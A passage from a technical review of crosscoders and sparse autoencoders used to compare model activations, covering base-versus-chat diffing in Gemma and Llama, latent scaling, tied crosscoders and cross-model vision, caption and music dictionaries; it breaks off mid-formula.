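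A concept can pass this test without being new. The fit uses the chat direction, so if fine-tuning rotated a concept by 60°, the ratio would fall to about half its value even if the concept's strength stayed the same. The fit also depends on the tokens where the latent is active, so both ratios can be close to zero if the base model has the concept but uses it on entirely different tokens. Minder and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot distinguish a concept learned in chat training from an old one whose activation pattern changed.

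### What the chat-only latents in Gemma 2 2B were

The team trained two crosscoders on activations from layer 13 of 26 in the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, run on a mixture of web text and chat logs. Each crosscoder had 73,728 latents. One used the L1 penalty and the other BatchTopK, and the team chose settings that gave both about 100 active latents per token. The BatchTopK crosscoder reconstructed slightly better, capturing 87.6% of the variance on held-out data compared with about 84% for the L1 crosscoder.

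Their labels were very different:

| Label | Relative decoder norm (maximum formula) | L1 | BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base-only | 0 to 0.1 | 1,437 | 5 |
| Chat-only | 0.9 to 1 | 3,176 | 134 |
| Shared | 0.4 to 0.6 | 53,569 | 62,373 |

Going by the labels, the L1 crosscoder found about 24 times as many chat concepts. But in latent scaling on 50 million tokens, 2,132 of its 3,176 chat-only latents (67%) had a ratio above 0.6, so fewer than a third could pass the thresholds of 0.5 and 0.2. On both ratios, 982 latents were below 0.6, 201 were below 0.4 and 13 were below 0.2.

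Both artifacts contributed. Many of the chat-only latents had reconstruction ratios in the same range as ordinary shared latents, which suggests decoupling. Error ratios reached about 0.5, so shrinkage was also substantial.

In the BatchTopK crosscoder, only one of the 134 chat-only latents had a ratio above 0.6. This could be because the list was shorter, so the team also compared equal numbers of latents, using the 3,176 BatchTopK latents with the highest relative decoder norms. The BatchTopK crosscoder had more chat-specific latents at every threshold, with 2,035 below 0.6, 979 below 0.4 and 301 below 0.2.

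The usual cut-off is also far too strict for a BatchTopK crosscoder. It labels 134 latents as chat-only, but several hundred more appear about as specific to the chat model when measured by latent scaling. The relative decoder norm is more useful for ranking latents in this crosscoder than for labelling them. Its correlation had a magnitude of 0.73 with the reconstruction ratio and 0.87 with the error ratio. In the L1 crosscoder, by contrast, ranking by norm and by latent scaling picked out substantially different latents.

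Some of the BatchTopK crosscoder's shared latents may differ between the base and chat models. Only 61% of them had a cosine similarity above 0.9 between their two decoder directions, compared with 90% in the L1 crosscoder. The directions of the remaining latents, roughly 24,000, differ noticeably. Some of that difference may be training noise, and nobody has checked how many of these latents represent concepts that the chat model uses differently. Minder and colleagues concentrated on the chat-only latents and left the shared ones mostly unexplored.

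The chat-only latents that BatchTopK found were often easy to understand. One is active on questions about experiences and feelings, especially the model's own. Its activation reaches 57 on "When were you scared?" but only 16 on "When are people scared?" Its reconstruction ratio is 0.43, so it narrowly passes the test, while a latent that is active after the model has refused a request has a ratio of 0.06. Others are active when a user states something false, asks for a summary, or requests harmful instructions.

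The team also measured interpretability automatically. A language model wrote a description of each latent from examples, and the score measured how well the description separated new active examples from inactive ones with similar meanings. The L1 latents with the highest ratios scored clearly worse than the BatchTopK latents, but those with the lowest ratios scored about as well. The L1 crosscoder therefore contained good chat latents among the false ones.

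### Pairs with the same direction

Decoupling should sometimes leave a visible pair of latents, one private to each model, with nearly the same direction. Minder and colleagues searched the L1 crosscoder for pairs of chat-only and base-only latents whose directions had a cosine similarity above 0.9, and found 109. They found none in a similar search of the BatchTopK crosscoder.

They then measured how often the two latents in a pair were strongly active together. Among the tokens on which at least one latent exceeds 70% of the pair's maximum activation, their divergence score is the share on which the other stays below 30%. The score ranges from 0, when the latents always activate together, to 1, when they never do.

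About 60% of the pairs were active mainly in different contexts. Pairs with substantial overlap are direct evidence of decoupling. But in a pair with a score close to 1, both models represent the concept in the same way and use it on different text. Calling either latent private would be misleading, although the concept's use has changed in some way.

The 109 pairs involve only 3% of the chat-only latents, while 67% have high ratios. A search for matching pairs would therefore miss most of the false labels, which must come from shrinkage or from decoupling in which the base side uses several latents or a less similar direction.

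### The same behavioral difference with different labels

To test whether the latents matter for behaviour, Minder and colleagues ran 512 chat conversations through the base model up to layer 13, changed the activations there, and passed the result through the remaining layers of the chat model. They compared the resulting next-token predictions with the chat model's own using KL divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. They used the divergence with unchanged base activations as the baseline.

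Replacing the base reconstruction with the chat reconstruction, using all the latents and keeping the base model's reconstruction error, closed 59% of the gap over whole responses and 78% on the second to tenth tokens. The gap is more than three times as large on those early tokens, because the opening of a reply largely determines whether the model answers, refuses or continues the text. The results for the L1 and BatchTopK crosscoders were almost identical.

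The team then added half of the latents at a time to the base activations, drawing on the 3,176 chat-only latents from the L1 crosscoder and the 3,176 top-ranked latents from BatchTopK. For BatchTopK, the half with the higher relative decoder norms closed 50% of the gap on the early tokens, and the other half closed 6%. For the L1 crosscoder, the higher half did no better than the lower half, and sometimes worse. But when the team ranked the same L1 latents by latent scaling, the best half came close to the BatchTopK result.

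So both dictionaries had captured the difference between the models equally well, but in the L1 crosscoder the useful latents and the artifacts had the same label. Anyone who already has an L1 crosscoder could correct much of the problem by relabelling its latents, without training a new one.

Some of the difference is closely tied to the chat format. About 40% of the BatchTopK crosscoder's chat-only latents are active mostly on template tokens, the special markers that separate the user's messages from the model's replies. Copying the chat model's activations on these tokens alone worked as well as, or slightly better than, adding the most chat-specific half of the latents. Chat models seem to gather information about the request at these positions, so the latents may be important. But the base model had little reason to learn these markers, so part of what looks like a new concept could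 be one the base model already represents at other positions.

### What the reconstruction leaves out

Over whole responses, the full set of latents left 41% of the gap open. To find out how much useful information the crosscoder had missed, Minder and colleagues did the opposite replacement, combining the base model's reconstruction with the chat model's reconstruction error. This closed slightly more of the gap than the latents had over whole responses, but less than half as much on the early tokens.

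*What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models* (Dumas, Minder and Nanda, 2025) reports both figures as about 60% for whole responses. The two can add up to more than 100% because either part alone may move a prediction most of the way. An auditor who reads only the latents would miss information that affects most of a reply, even if the latents are correctly labelled.

The same post compares the crosscoder with a sparse autoencoder trained on the difference between chat and base activations. The autoencoder's reconstruction closed 88% of the gap, while its error closed only 30%. A version with 2,304 latents still closed 82%, so the advantage does not depend on a large dictionary. Such an autoencoder avoids decoupling because it has no base-only latents to pair with chat-only ones. However, its input is only the difference, so it cannot distinguish a new concept from a stronger version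 of an old one. Dumas and colleagues therefore combine it with latent scaling, and they doubt that crosscoders should be the default method for this kind of comparison.

### Other models and other kinds of fine-tuning

Minder and colleagues repeated the measurements on two chat models from the Llama 3 family and on two models with more specialized training, Meditron3 and Nemotron. Meditron3 is the Gemma chat model trained further on medical text. Nemotron is a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model made by applying additional reinforcement learning to a distilled DeepSeek model. In the table, a private latent counts as false if its ratio is above 0.6.

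| Fine-tuned model | Private latents, L1 | False, L1 | Private latents, BatchTopK | False, BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B chat | 3,176 | 67.1% | 134 | 0.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B chat | 2,442 | 49.5% | 97 | 13.4% |
| Llama 3.2 1B chat | 1,844 | 58.1% | 17 | 11.8% |
| Meditron3 | 246 | 95.5% | 0 | None to test |
| Nemotron | 59 | 98.3% | 0 | None to test |

The percentages are approximate. For Llama 3.1 8B, the paper reports 1,210 latents above 0.6 and 1,594 below it. These add up to more than the 2,442 private latents, so the two counts must cover somewhat different sets. Even so, the L1 penalty clearly produced many false private latents in every pair of models, and nearly all private latents were false when the fine-tuning was more specialized.

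The team reports a false rate of 0% for BatchTopK on Meditron3 and Nemotron, but only because no latent reached the cut-off. Latent scaling found 158 latents below 0.6 for Meditron3 and 22 for Nemotron. Someone who relied on the relative decoder norm would have concluded that medical training and reinforcement learning added nothing. This matters even more for narrow fine-tuning, for which Kassem and colleagues adopted BatchTopK to avoid the artifacts of L1 but still had to deal with its bias toward shared latents.

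BatchTopK also needed careful tuning. On Llama 3.1 8B, the team had to start with shorter decoder directions to make training converge. They also began with 1,000 active latents and reduced the number to 200 over 5,000 steps, because otherwise many latents would have died.

The open Gemma crosscoder, which Kissane and colleagues trained independently, gave a milder version of the same result. Minder and colleagues count 265 chat-only and 98 base-only latents in it, slightly more than the replication's own counts, perhaps because of a different cut-off. About 18% of the chat-only latents had reconstruction ratios within the central 95% of the range for shared latents, and error ratios were even higher than in Minder and colleagues' own L1 crosscoder. Shrinkage therefore seems to have been the larger problem in the open crosscoder. Its training data did not use Gemma's chat template, and it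 had fewer than a quarter as many latents as theirs. Either difference might explain why so few of its latents were private.

Llama 3.1 8B is the largest model in these tests, and all the main experiments used a single middle layer. The mechanism does not depend on model size, but the error rates might. So far, they vary by a factor of two between models under L1, with no clear trend from 1 to 8 billion parameters.

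### Why private latents are dense

Mishra-Sharma and colleagues compared a small base model similar to Claude 3 Sonnet with a version that Anthropic had fine-tuned only to be helpful. They counted latents as private if their relative decoder norms were above 0.95 or below 0.05. The private latents were roughly ten times as dense as the shared ones, which the team attributed to competition between the two kinds. This finding motivated their toy model.

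The Gemma results suggest that shrinkage contributes too. Among the L1 crosscoder's chat-only latents, the rank correlation between how often a latent was active and its error ratio was 0.83. The most frequently active latents therefore tended to be those whose concept was also present in the base model, but which the crosscoder did not represent there. A latent that covers several concepts would fit this pattern, since the base model is likely to have at least some of them.

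Shrinkage cannot be the whole explanation, though, because the BatchTopK crosscoder had almost none of it and its private latents were still denser than its shared ones. Dumas and colleagues report that autoencoders trained on the chat model alone, or on the difference in activations, found chat-specific latents without this excess of frequently active ones. That supports the competition account, because chat latents in these dictionaries don't have to compete with latents that help reconstruct two models at once.

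Shared latents can also show differences between the models, though less conspicuously. In the Claude comparison, shared latents whose two directions had low cosine similarity were often specific to one context or even one token. An analyst who looks only at private latents would miss these more precise signs of change.

### Why the two private groups can be the same size

The two Claude models also had almost equal numbers of private latents with similar meanings, as expected if the crosscoder stores common concepts twice. *SAE on activation differences* (2025) likewise describes one model's private latents as often resembling the other's.

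In Gemma, however, chat-only latents outnumber base-only ones, by 2.2 to 1 in the L1 crosscoder and by 134 to 5 in the BatchTopK crosscoder. This fits Mishra-Sharma and colleagues' suspicion that the symmetry is peculiar to Anthropic's models or training setup. But the imbalance could also arise because Gemma's chat model has larger activations than its base model. An L1 penalty would then erase the weaker base side of a shared latent more often than the chat side, adding false chat-only latents but no false base-only ones. Apart from these false latents, common concepts could still be splitting into equal numbers of chat-only and base-only latents. Comparing the groups after rescaling the activations would help to settle this, but none of these teams reports having done so.

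### Tied crosscoders

If fine-tuning changes when a concept is active, an ordinary crosscoder has no good way to represent the result, because each latent has one activation for both models. A tied crosscoder gives each concept a group of three latents instead. One has an activation sᵢ that both models use, and the others have activations pᵢ and qᵢ for the base and chat models alone. All three use the same pair of decoder directions:

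x̂ᴬ = bᴬ + Σᵢ (sᵢ + pᵢ) dᵢᴬ  and  x̂ᴮ = bᴮ + Σᵢ (sᵢ + qᵢ) dᵢᴮ

Here A is the base model and B is the chat model. When both use the concept, sᵢ is active. When only the chat model uses it, qᵢ is active but remains tied to the concept's representation in the base model. An ordinary L1 penalty would penalize sᵢ as much as pᵢ and qᵢ together, so the design includes a factor η, greater than 1, that reduces the penalty on the shared activation. If η is too large, training starts to group unrelated concepts together.

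A tied crosscoder trained on Gemma 2 2B, with 16,384 groups and η = 2, contained several groups for refusals. In one, the chat latent was active when the assistant refused a user's request, and the base latent was active on refusals in ordinary question-and-answer text. In another, the chat latent was also active on refusals, but the base latent was active on legal and medical disclaimers. Each chat latent might have looked like a new concept in an ordinary crosscoder, but its pairing with a base latent suggests which existing concept fine-tuning adapted.

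A small fine-tuning experiment shows how such a change can produce a false pair. Researchers trained two copies of Gemma 2 2B to predict the last word of passages ending in "blue" or "green". For one copy, they swapped the two colours in half of the passages, which made the concepts more closely associated. An ordinary crosscoder trained on both copies had a private blue-and-green latent for each, and the two latents' directions had a cosine similarity of 0.97. Both copies represented both colours and differed only in how strongly the colours were associated.

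The pair did not appear when the researchers compared the altered copy with the original Gemma instead. The altered copy had a private blue-and-green latent, but its closest counterpart was a shared latent (cosine similarity 0.91), so a search limited to base-only latents would have missed that counterpart.

In the tied crosscoder, no chat latent was active on more tokens than the shared latent in its group, so there was no sign of a wholly new chat concept. This fits the view that fine-tuning mostly adapts what a model already has, but the evidence is weak because the training loss penalizes shared activations less, which encourages this outcome, and the experiment used only one value of η. The design also has twice as many parameters as an ordinary crosscoder with one latent per group, so its latents may be clearer partly because of its size.

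### Comparing alignment methods with a reserved shared block

*Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* uses crosscoders to compare six ways of training a model on human preferences. It applies each method to Llama 3.2, SmolLM3 and Qwen3, which have 3 to 4 billion parameters, giving eighteen pairs of original and retrained models. To discourage false private latents, it forces 6% of each dictionary to be shared, following the idea of designated shared latents, and adds cross-reconstruction to the loss.

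Most latents were shared under every method. KTO and ORPO, the two methods with the most sharing, had opposite effects. On Llama, a linear classifier distinguished preferred from rejected answers with 84% accuracy using the original model's activations, 96% after KTO, and 79% after ORPO. The study attributes the drop under ORPO to the weakening of shared latents. A high proportion of shared latents can therefore accompany either higher or lower accuracy.

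The proportion is also uncertain. Between 94% and 97% of the latents in each dictionary were dead, so at most 5.7% were in use. Training had forced 6% to be shared, so in principle every working latent could have come from that reserved block. The study does not give separate death rates for the reserved and ordinary latents, which would be needed to tell how much of the sharing comes from the models rather than from the training setup.

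The labels have a similar problem. The study fits its boundaries to the data, and in seventeen of the eighteen runs it counts any latent above 0.5 on the sum formula as private to the retrained model, even though a latent with equal decoder lengths in both models scores 0.5. A latent would count as private if its decoder direction were just 1% longer after training, whereas Minder and colleagues' rule would require it to be five times as long. The private groups may therefore be mostly shared latents with slightly unequal lengths, which latent scaling could test with little compute.

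## Measurements across architectures and modalities

Researchers can't look for a latent's direction in another model if the two were trained separately, because their coordinates are unrelated and often differ in number. To compare vision models, image and caption encoders, or language models such as Llama and Qwen, they instead check when a latent is active in each model, what kind of input activates it, and whether one model's code can reconstruct another's activations. The dictionary's design can inflate scores on all three measures, making the models seem to have more in common than they do.

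### One random encoder per step

In *Universal Sparse Autoencoders*, Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues (2025) introduced the cross-reconstruction design described earlier and used it to train a dictionary of 6,144 latents on three vision models. DINOv2 learns from images alone, SigLIP learns to match images with captions, and ViT learns to classify images. The team rescaled each model's final-layer activations to a similar range and aligned the models' image patches so that all three described the same part of the image.

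Encoding and decoding every model at every step would take a lot of memory, which is why only one randomly chosen model i supplies the TopK code Z⁽ⁱ⁾. With A⁽ʲ⁾ for model j's activations and D⁽ʲ⁾ for its decoder, the loss is

Σⱼ ‖A⁽ʲ⁾ − Z⁽ⁱ⁾D⁽ʲ⁾‖

The step then updates only the selected model's encoder and decoder. When DINOv2 supplies the code, training therefore pushes its encoder towards latents that the other decoders can already use. This should discourage the duplication described earlier, in which each model uses its own latent for the same concept. Duplicates can still occur because TopK gives no training signal to latents outside the top k, so an encoder may never activate the latent that the other models use.

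The team measured reconstruction with R², which is 1 for a perfect copy and 0 for always predicting the average. When each model's activations were reconstructed from its own code, R² was 0.77 for DINOv2, 0.61 for SigLIP and 0.59 for ViT. Autoencoders trained on each model alone scored about 0.8, 0.7 and 0.7. Each model's code also reconstructed the other two models' activations better than predicting their averages would, so the codes contain some common information.

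### Active equally often, or active together

To find out which latents the models share, Thasarathan and colleagues first counted how often each latent was active in each model. If pᵢ is model i's share of a latent's total activity, the firing entropy for M models is

−(1/log M) Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ

The normalized entropy of a latent's use across the three models is 1 if all three use it equally often and 0 if only one uses it. More than 1,000 latents had values at or near 1. Another large group had values around 0.6, close to the value for a latent that two models use equally often and the third never uses (log 2 / log 3 = 0.63). Few latents had values below 0.2.

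But a latent can have an entropy of 1 without representing the same thing in each model. A latent that is active on 1,000 patches in each model has an entropy of 1 even if the three sets of patches don't overlap. The team also measured the co-fire proportion, the share of a latent's activity in one model that coincides with activity in both of the others. Among the 1,000 latents that contributed most to reconstruction, only the top one or two hundred co-fired on more than about half of their patches. The proportion was 0.34 for SigLIP, 0.33 for ViT and 0.27 for DINOv2. So when a latent was active in DINOv2, it was usually inactive in at least one of the other models.

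A latent that is active very often can also have a high co-fire proportion by chance. If three models each used a latent on a random 80% of patches, 64% of its activity in any one of them would coincide with activity in both others. Frequency also complicates the team's conclusion that the most important concepts are the most universal. They found a correlation of 0.63 between a latent's number of co-fires and its contribution to reconstruction, rising to 0.89 among latents with at least 1,000 co-fires. A latent that is active more often has more chances to co-fire and contributes more to the average reconstruction, so some correlation is likely even if importance and universality are unrelated.

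The universal dictionary also differed from dictionaries trained on one model. After matching latents one to one, the team found that 38% of ViT's decoder directions had a cosine similarity above 0.5 with their counterparts, compared with 26% for DINOv2 and 23% for SigLIP. Joint training may find concepts that separate training misses, as the team suggests, but two autoencoders trained on the same model also learn different directions. Comparing two such autoencoders would show how much of the difference comes from joint training.

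### Latents that only one vision model uses

Latents with low entropy may reflect real differences between the vision models. Some that are active only in DINOv2 respond to lines converging towards a vanishing point, to tilted scenes, or to the top face of a box. One that is active only in SigLIP responds to both star shapes and the printed word "star". These latents fit the models' training, since DINOv2 learns to recognize the same scene in different crops and SigLIP learns from captions.

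The examples are plausible private concepts, but they were selected, and low entropy only shows that the other models don't use that particular latent. ViT could represent converging lines with a different latent or a combination of several. Testing this would require something like latent scaling, along with a way to translate between the models' coordinates.

The labels also depend on the images, so a latent that looks shared on one collection could look private on another. When Thasarathan and colleagues used the same trained dictionary on photographs of textures, they found three clear groups of latents, used by one, two or all three models. On ImageNet, the single-model group had been very small.

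Even a widely shared latent may not represent quite the same thing in every model. For each model, an image was generated to activate a given latent as strongly as possible. For a latent that responds to brown grass in photographs, some models' images also contained birds. For several simple shapes and textures, DINOv2's images showed the pattern at a much larger scale than the other models' images did.

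### Choosing latents jointly

*SPARC* compares this design with one that makes all the encoders use the same latents. The test used DINOv2 and CLIP's image and caption encoders on 1.7 million captioned pictures from Open Images, with 8,192 latents and 64 selected at a time. It also included versions in which each encoder selected its own 64 latents, and versions without cross-reconstruction. *SPARC* calls a latent dead in an encoder if it never activates there.

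| Method | Alive in all three | Alive in two | Alive in one | Dead in all | Concept overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint selection, cross-reconstruction | 84.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 15.6% | 0.80 |
| Joint selection only | 98.2% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 1.6% | 0.73 |
| Separate selection, cross-reconstruction | 43.6% | 48.8% | 7.6% | 0.0% | 0.26 |
| Separate selection only | 85.7% | 14.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.17 |
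| Universal sparse autoencoder | 45.3% | 33.6% | 17.7% | 3.5% | 0.22 |

Joint selection produces the 84.4% almost by construction. All three encoders use the 64 latents with the highest total scores, and each encoder sets its own negative scores to zero. A latent that is never selected is therefore dead in all three encoders, while a selected latent is usually alive in all three. The exception is a latent whose score in one encoder is negative every time it is selected, which presumably explains the 0.2% in the second row.

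Being alive in all three encoders is also weak evidence that a latent is aligned across them. With separate selection and no cross-reconstruction, nothing in training connects latent 57 in DINOv2 with latent 57 in CLIP, yet 85.7% of latents are alive in all three encoders. Adding cross-reconstruction cut this to 43.6% while slightly improving concept overlap. Most of the newly dead latents were in the caption encoder, where 45% of latents were dead, compared with 2% in DINOv2, possibly because captions omit much of what is in a picture and so don't activate many visual latents.

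### Is the concept overlap independent of joint selection?

To measure concept overlap, the team takes the 50 test images that activate a latent most strongly in each encoder and counts their human-assigned labels. If the counts for label c are a_c in one encoder and b_c in another, the overlap is

Σ_c min(a_c, b_c) / Σ_c max(a_c, b_c)

For example, if one encoder's images have 40 cats and 10 dogs and another's have 30 cats and 20 dogs, the overlap is (30 + 10)/(40 + 20) = 0.67. The three unrelated autoencoders scored 0.17, so that is roughly the overlap to expect by chance. The universal autoencoder's 0.22 is barely higher.

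The overlap is more informative than the count of live latents because the human labels don't depend on the dictionary, but it is still affected by joint selection. With 64 of 8,192 latents selected per image, a live latent is selected on roughly 1,000 of the 113,000 test images. These images are the same for all three encoders, so each encoder's top 50 must come from this common pool. Suppose DINOv2 scores a cat latent so highly that DINOv2 alone determines when the latent is selected. The pool would then be mostly cats, and so would the caption encoder's top 50, even if its own scores for that latent were small and unrelated to cats. Joint selection, which creates the common pool, reaches 0.73 without cross-reconstruction, so it accounts for most of the improvement.

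Dead latents probably affect the overlap as well. The full method's scores vary much more than those of joint selection alone, which would happen if the 15.6% of latents that are dead counted as zero and the rest averaged about 0.95. If dead latents count as zero for the other methods too, the average overlap among pairs of encoders in which a latent is alive would be about 0.43 for separate selection with cross-reconstruction and 0.38 for the universal autoencoder. Joint selection would still have a large advantage, but part of the reported gap of 0.22 to 0.80 would come from the difference in live latents.

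Joint selection also raises the cross-reconstruction scores. With it, a caption's code reconstructs DINOv2's activations with an R² of 0.41, compared with about zero for the universal autoencoder. However, DINOv2's own scores helped choose the latents in the caption's code, so the prediction uses some information about the target. Selecting latents from the caption alone, as Ognev and colleagues did for language models, would be a fairer test.

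The universal autoencoder may also have done unusually badly in this comparison. It reconstructed DINOv2's activations from their own code with an R² of 0.11, whereas Thasarathan and colleagues reported 0.77 on their own data. Zhu and Luo retrained both designs on ImageNet and found a smaller gap between them. The universal autoencoder scored 0.61 from a model's own code and 0.20 from another model's, while joint selection scored 0.55 and 0.41.

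Joint selection seems to make codes more transferable but each model's own reconstruction somewhat worse. In *SPARC*, the caption encoder's R² from its own code was 0.73 with joint selection and 0.87 with separate selection. Single latents also became worse at detecting labelled objects from captions, with a prediction error of 0.56 for the full method and 0.49 for the unrelated autoencoders, compared with 0.69 for guessing.

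### Images, captions and music

Earlier studies found that when one autoencoder is trained on both image and caption embeddings, most of its latents respond to only one modality. Kaushik and colleagues also found many such latents, including in music and its descriptions, which they believe they are the first to study in this way. They then tested the group-sparse penalty and random masking described earlier. The table shows how many latents were active at least once for images, captions or both across 10,000 held-out pairs.

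| Embeddings and training data | Training | Images only | Captions only | Both | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SigLIP2, CC3M | Ordinary | 1,590 | 2,234 | 3,206 | 5,258 |
| SigLIP2, CC3M | Group-sparse, masked | 1,346 | 2,095 | 6,972 | 1,875 |
| AIMv2, CC3M | Ordinary | 232 | 231 | 2,152 | 9,673 |
| AIMv2, CC3M | Group-sparse, masked | 185 | 216 | 3,910 | 7,977 |
| CLIP, MS-COCO | Ordinary | 2,118 | 652 | 5,364 | 58 |
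| CLIP, MS-COCO | Group-sparse, masked | 603 | 635 | 6,909 | 45 |

With ordinary training, 54% of the live latents served a single modality for SigLIP2, 34% for CLIP on MS-COCO and 18% for AIMv2. These percentages probably understate the splitting, because a latent active for thousands of images and a single caption counts as serving both modalities.

The new training method more than doubled the number of SigLIP2 latents that served both modalities, but only slightly reduced the number that served one, from 3,824 to 3,441. The fall in dead latents was equal to about 90% of the increase in shared latents. The method seems to have activated unused latents more than it merged split concepts, although changes to individual latents cannot be inferred from totals. On MS-COCO, where almost no latents were dead to begin with, the number serving only one modality fell by more than half.

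Zero-shot classification is a stricter test. It compares the code of an image with the codes of class names such as "cat" and picks the most similar. If image and text codes shared no latents, every similarity would be zero and accuracy on the 1,000 ImageNet classes would be at chance, or 0.1%. Dictionaries trained on CLIP embeddings of CC3M reached 30% with ordinary training, 35% with the group-sparse penalty and 37% with both the penalty and masking. Even the ordinary dictionary is therefore far from completely split. CLIP's own embeddings reach 69%, so all three dictionaries lose a lot of the information that connects images with text.

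For music, genre recognition accuracy rose from 38% to 67%, close to the 71% of the original embeddings. The group-sparse penalty without masking did slightly better, at 71%. Masking helped with instrument recognition, where accuracy reached 35%, marginally above the 34% of the original embeddings.

The effects of dictionary size are consistent with wider dictionaries having more room for duplicates. Kaushik and colleagues found that with 64 active latents, the ordinary dictionary's ImageNet accuracy fell from 36% to 30% as its width grew from 2,048 to 8,192 latents, though with 16 active latents it hardly changed. In *SPARC*, widening the dictionary usually improved each model's own reconstruction but worsened cross-reconstruction when each encoder selected its own latents, whereas it improved cross-reconstruction when latents were selected jointly.

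Splitting also interferes with naming latents. A common shortcut is to name each latent after the word whose CLIP embedding is closest to its direction. Kaushik and colleagues used this method to explain a classifier that detects blonde hair in photographs. The leading latents had names such as "blonde woman" with the group-sparse dictionary, but their names included "cactus" with the ordinary one. A direction that represents blonde hair in images may not be close to any sensible word if captions represent blonde hair with a different direction.

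Lee and colleagues compared the group-sparse penalty with their alternative, which trains separate dictionaries and then pairs the latents whose activations correlate best. Given an image, the ordinary shared dictionary ranked the right caption first 6% of the time, compared with 7% for the group-sparse penalty and 16% for matching after training. On zero-shot ImageNet classification, the two methods were about equal, at 27% and 25%, compared with 16% for the ordinary shared dictionary. The separate dictionaries performed no better than chance on either task before matching, so the improvement shows that they had already learned corresponding latents, but in different orders.

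### A gate between shared and private dictionaries

In their main experiment, Zhu and Luo train the gated dictionary on ViT, SigLIP and DINOv2. The encoder keeps 32 of 6,144 latents for each patch. A latent with activation zⱼ and gate gⱼ contributes gⱼzⱼ to the shared decoder and (1 − gⱼ)zⱼ to the model's private decoder. A small penalty on gⱼ(1 − gⱼ) pushes each gate towards 0 or 1.

If training minimized only the total reconstruction error, the private decoders could reconstruct everything, leaving the dictionary fully split. Zhu and Luo therefore add a second reconstruction loss, with half the weight, that uses only the shared decoder. Suppose a concept has strength 1 and a private decoder reconstructs it perfectly. The total error is 0, but the shared-only error is 1, which adds 0.5 to the loss. Moving the concept to the shared decoder removes this penalty.

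The shared-only loss applies the same penalty to a concept that only one model has, so on its own it would move that concept into the shared dictionary too, as a falsely shared latent. A third term counteracts this by penalizing differences between the models' shared codes on the same patch. Which concepts end up shared therefore depends on the relative weights of these terms. When Zhu and Luo gave the shared-only loss more weight, the shared decoder reconstructed better, but the models' shared codes became less useful for finding the same image across models. They acknowledge that they have no principled way to choose the strength of the gate penalty.

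On average, the full reconstruction had an R² of 0.60, the shared part alone 0.54 and the private parts alone 0.11. The parts' scores add up to more than the total because the parts overlap in what they explain. Zhu and Luo correctly conclude that the shared dictionary retains most of the reconstruction. However, the shared-only loss trains the shared decoder to explain as much as it can, so this result does not imply that the models have most of their concepts in common.

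The score of 0.54 also comes from decoding each model's own code. If ViT used one third of the shared latents, SigLIP another third and DINOv2 the rest, each could reconstruct its own activations well, and the shared score would be just as high even though no latent was shared in practice. Zhu and Luo report scores of 0.20 and 0.41 for earlier designs, but those come from the harder task of reconstructing one model's activations from another's code, so they are not directly comparable with 0.54.

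Retrieval tests whether the shared parts agree across models. In an experiment with a fourth model, ConvNeXt, Zhu and Luo used one model's shared reconstruction of an image to search for the same image among another model's reconstructions of 5,000 images. The right image ranked first 3% of the time and in the top 50 for 21% of searches, compared with 0.02% and 1% by chance. The shared parts therefore have something in common, but most images fell outside the top 50 even though the shared R² was again about 0.54.

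None of these scores measures what a latent means. Zhu and Luo illustrate shared latents with pictures that have recognizable themes, such as clouds and children, but they choose the pictures by average activation across models, so one model could determine most of the selection. They also show that the ten most important shared latents are usually enough to reproduce a classifier's prediction. This is evidence that the latents carry information that matters for each model, but the same latent could matter in two models for different reasons. Checking its meaning would require selecting the images that activate it separately for each model and then comparing them, as in the concept overlap test.

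Adding a model also changes what counts as private. With ViT, ConvNeXt and DINOv2, the shared part scored about 0.58 and the parts private to each model scored 0.11. Adding SigLIP lowered the shared score to 0.54 and raised the private score to 0.15. Zhu and Luo expected this, since a concept that three models share may be missing from a fourth. With only one shared decoder and one private decoder per model, the dictionary has no separate place for a concept that only some of the models share.

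### A mixture-of-experts model and a dense model

A mixture-of-experts model sends each token through only a few of its many small subnetworks, whereas a dense model uses all its parameters on every token. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* trains a five-layer model of each kind from scratch on the same billion tokens of scientific papers, code and stories. The two models use the same number of parameters per token. A crosscoder on their third layers captured about 87% of the variance.

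A standard crosscoder labelled many latents as shared although their two decoder directions were nearly at right angles. The angle between directions from two separately trained models does not indicate whether they represent the same concept, so this result does not support the study's interpretation that the crosscoder overestimates what the models share.

The team then designated some latents as shared. The reduced penalty recommended for fine-tuned models gave poor reconstructions, so they had to raise it to about 0.7 times the normal rate. The resulting crosscoder had 18,940 shared latents, 3,226 private to the dense model and 910 private to the mixture-of-experts model. The designated latents had a cosine similarity near 1, as the design requires, but some of the other shared latents had almost exactly opposite directions.

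The forced sharing could explain the opposite directions. Suppose a concept has direction a in the dense model and b in the other. A designated latent can represent only a compromise, such as (a + b)/2, in both models. An ordinary latent can supply the correction, with direction (a − b)/2 in the dense model and −(a − b)/2 in the other. Together they reconstruct a and b exactly. The ordinary latent's two directions have equal lengths and a cosine of −1, so it counts as shared, but it represents no concept of its own and takes up a second active slot. Nobody has tested whether this happened here.

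The counts of private latents are also uncertain. The latents' distribution had no clear peaks to separate the groups, and the study set the boundaries at 0.3 and 0.7 on the maximum formula. With these boundaries, a latent counts as private even if its shorter direction is 60% as long as its longer one, while the limit under Minder and colleagues' rule is 20%. Larger activations in the dense model could also have moved latents into that model's private group.

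The study concludes that the mixture-of-experts model has fewer and more specialized concepts. But its private latents were active more often than the shared ones, which one would not expect of specialized concepts. The dense model's private latents were active less often than the shared ones. The mixture-of-experts result would fit the competition described earlier, in which a few private latents each cover several concepts, but the team left the question of what the latents represent to future work.

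## Tests that intervene on the dictionary or on the models

Decoder lengths show which models a latent writes to, but not which models it reads from. A crosscoder adds up encoder contributions from all its inputs, so a latent could get its whole activation from one input and still help reconstruct the others. One can test for this by removing an input and checking whether the latent stays active.

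### Writing to eight layers and reading from two

In *fmxcoders*, Demou, Koromilas and colleagues (2026) ran this test on crosscoders that join eight layers of a single model. They used four small language models, from GPT-2 Small to Gemma 2 2B, and gave each crosscoder 16,384 latents, with an average of 64 active per token.

Their first score, norm coherence, describes where a latent writes. If Nₗ is the length of its decoder direction at layer l, the score is

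Σₗ Nₗ / maxₗ Nₗ

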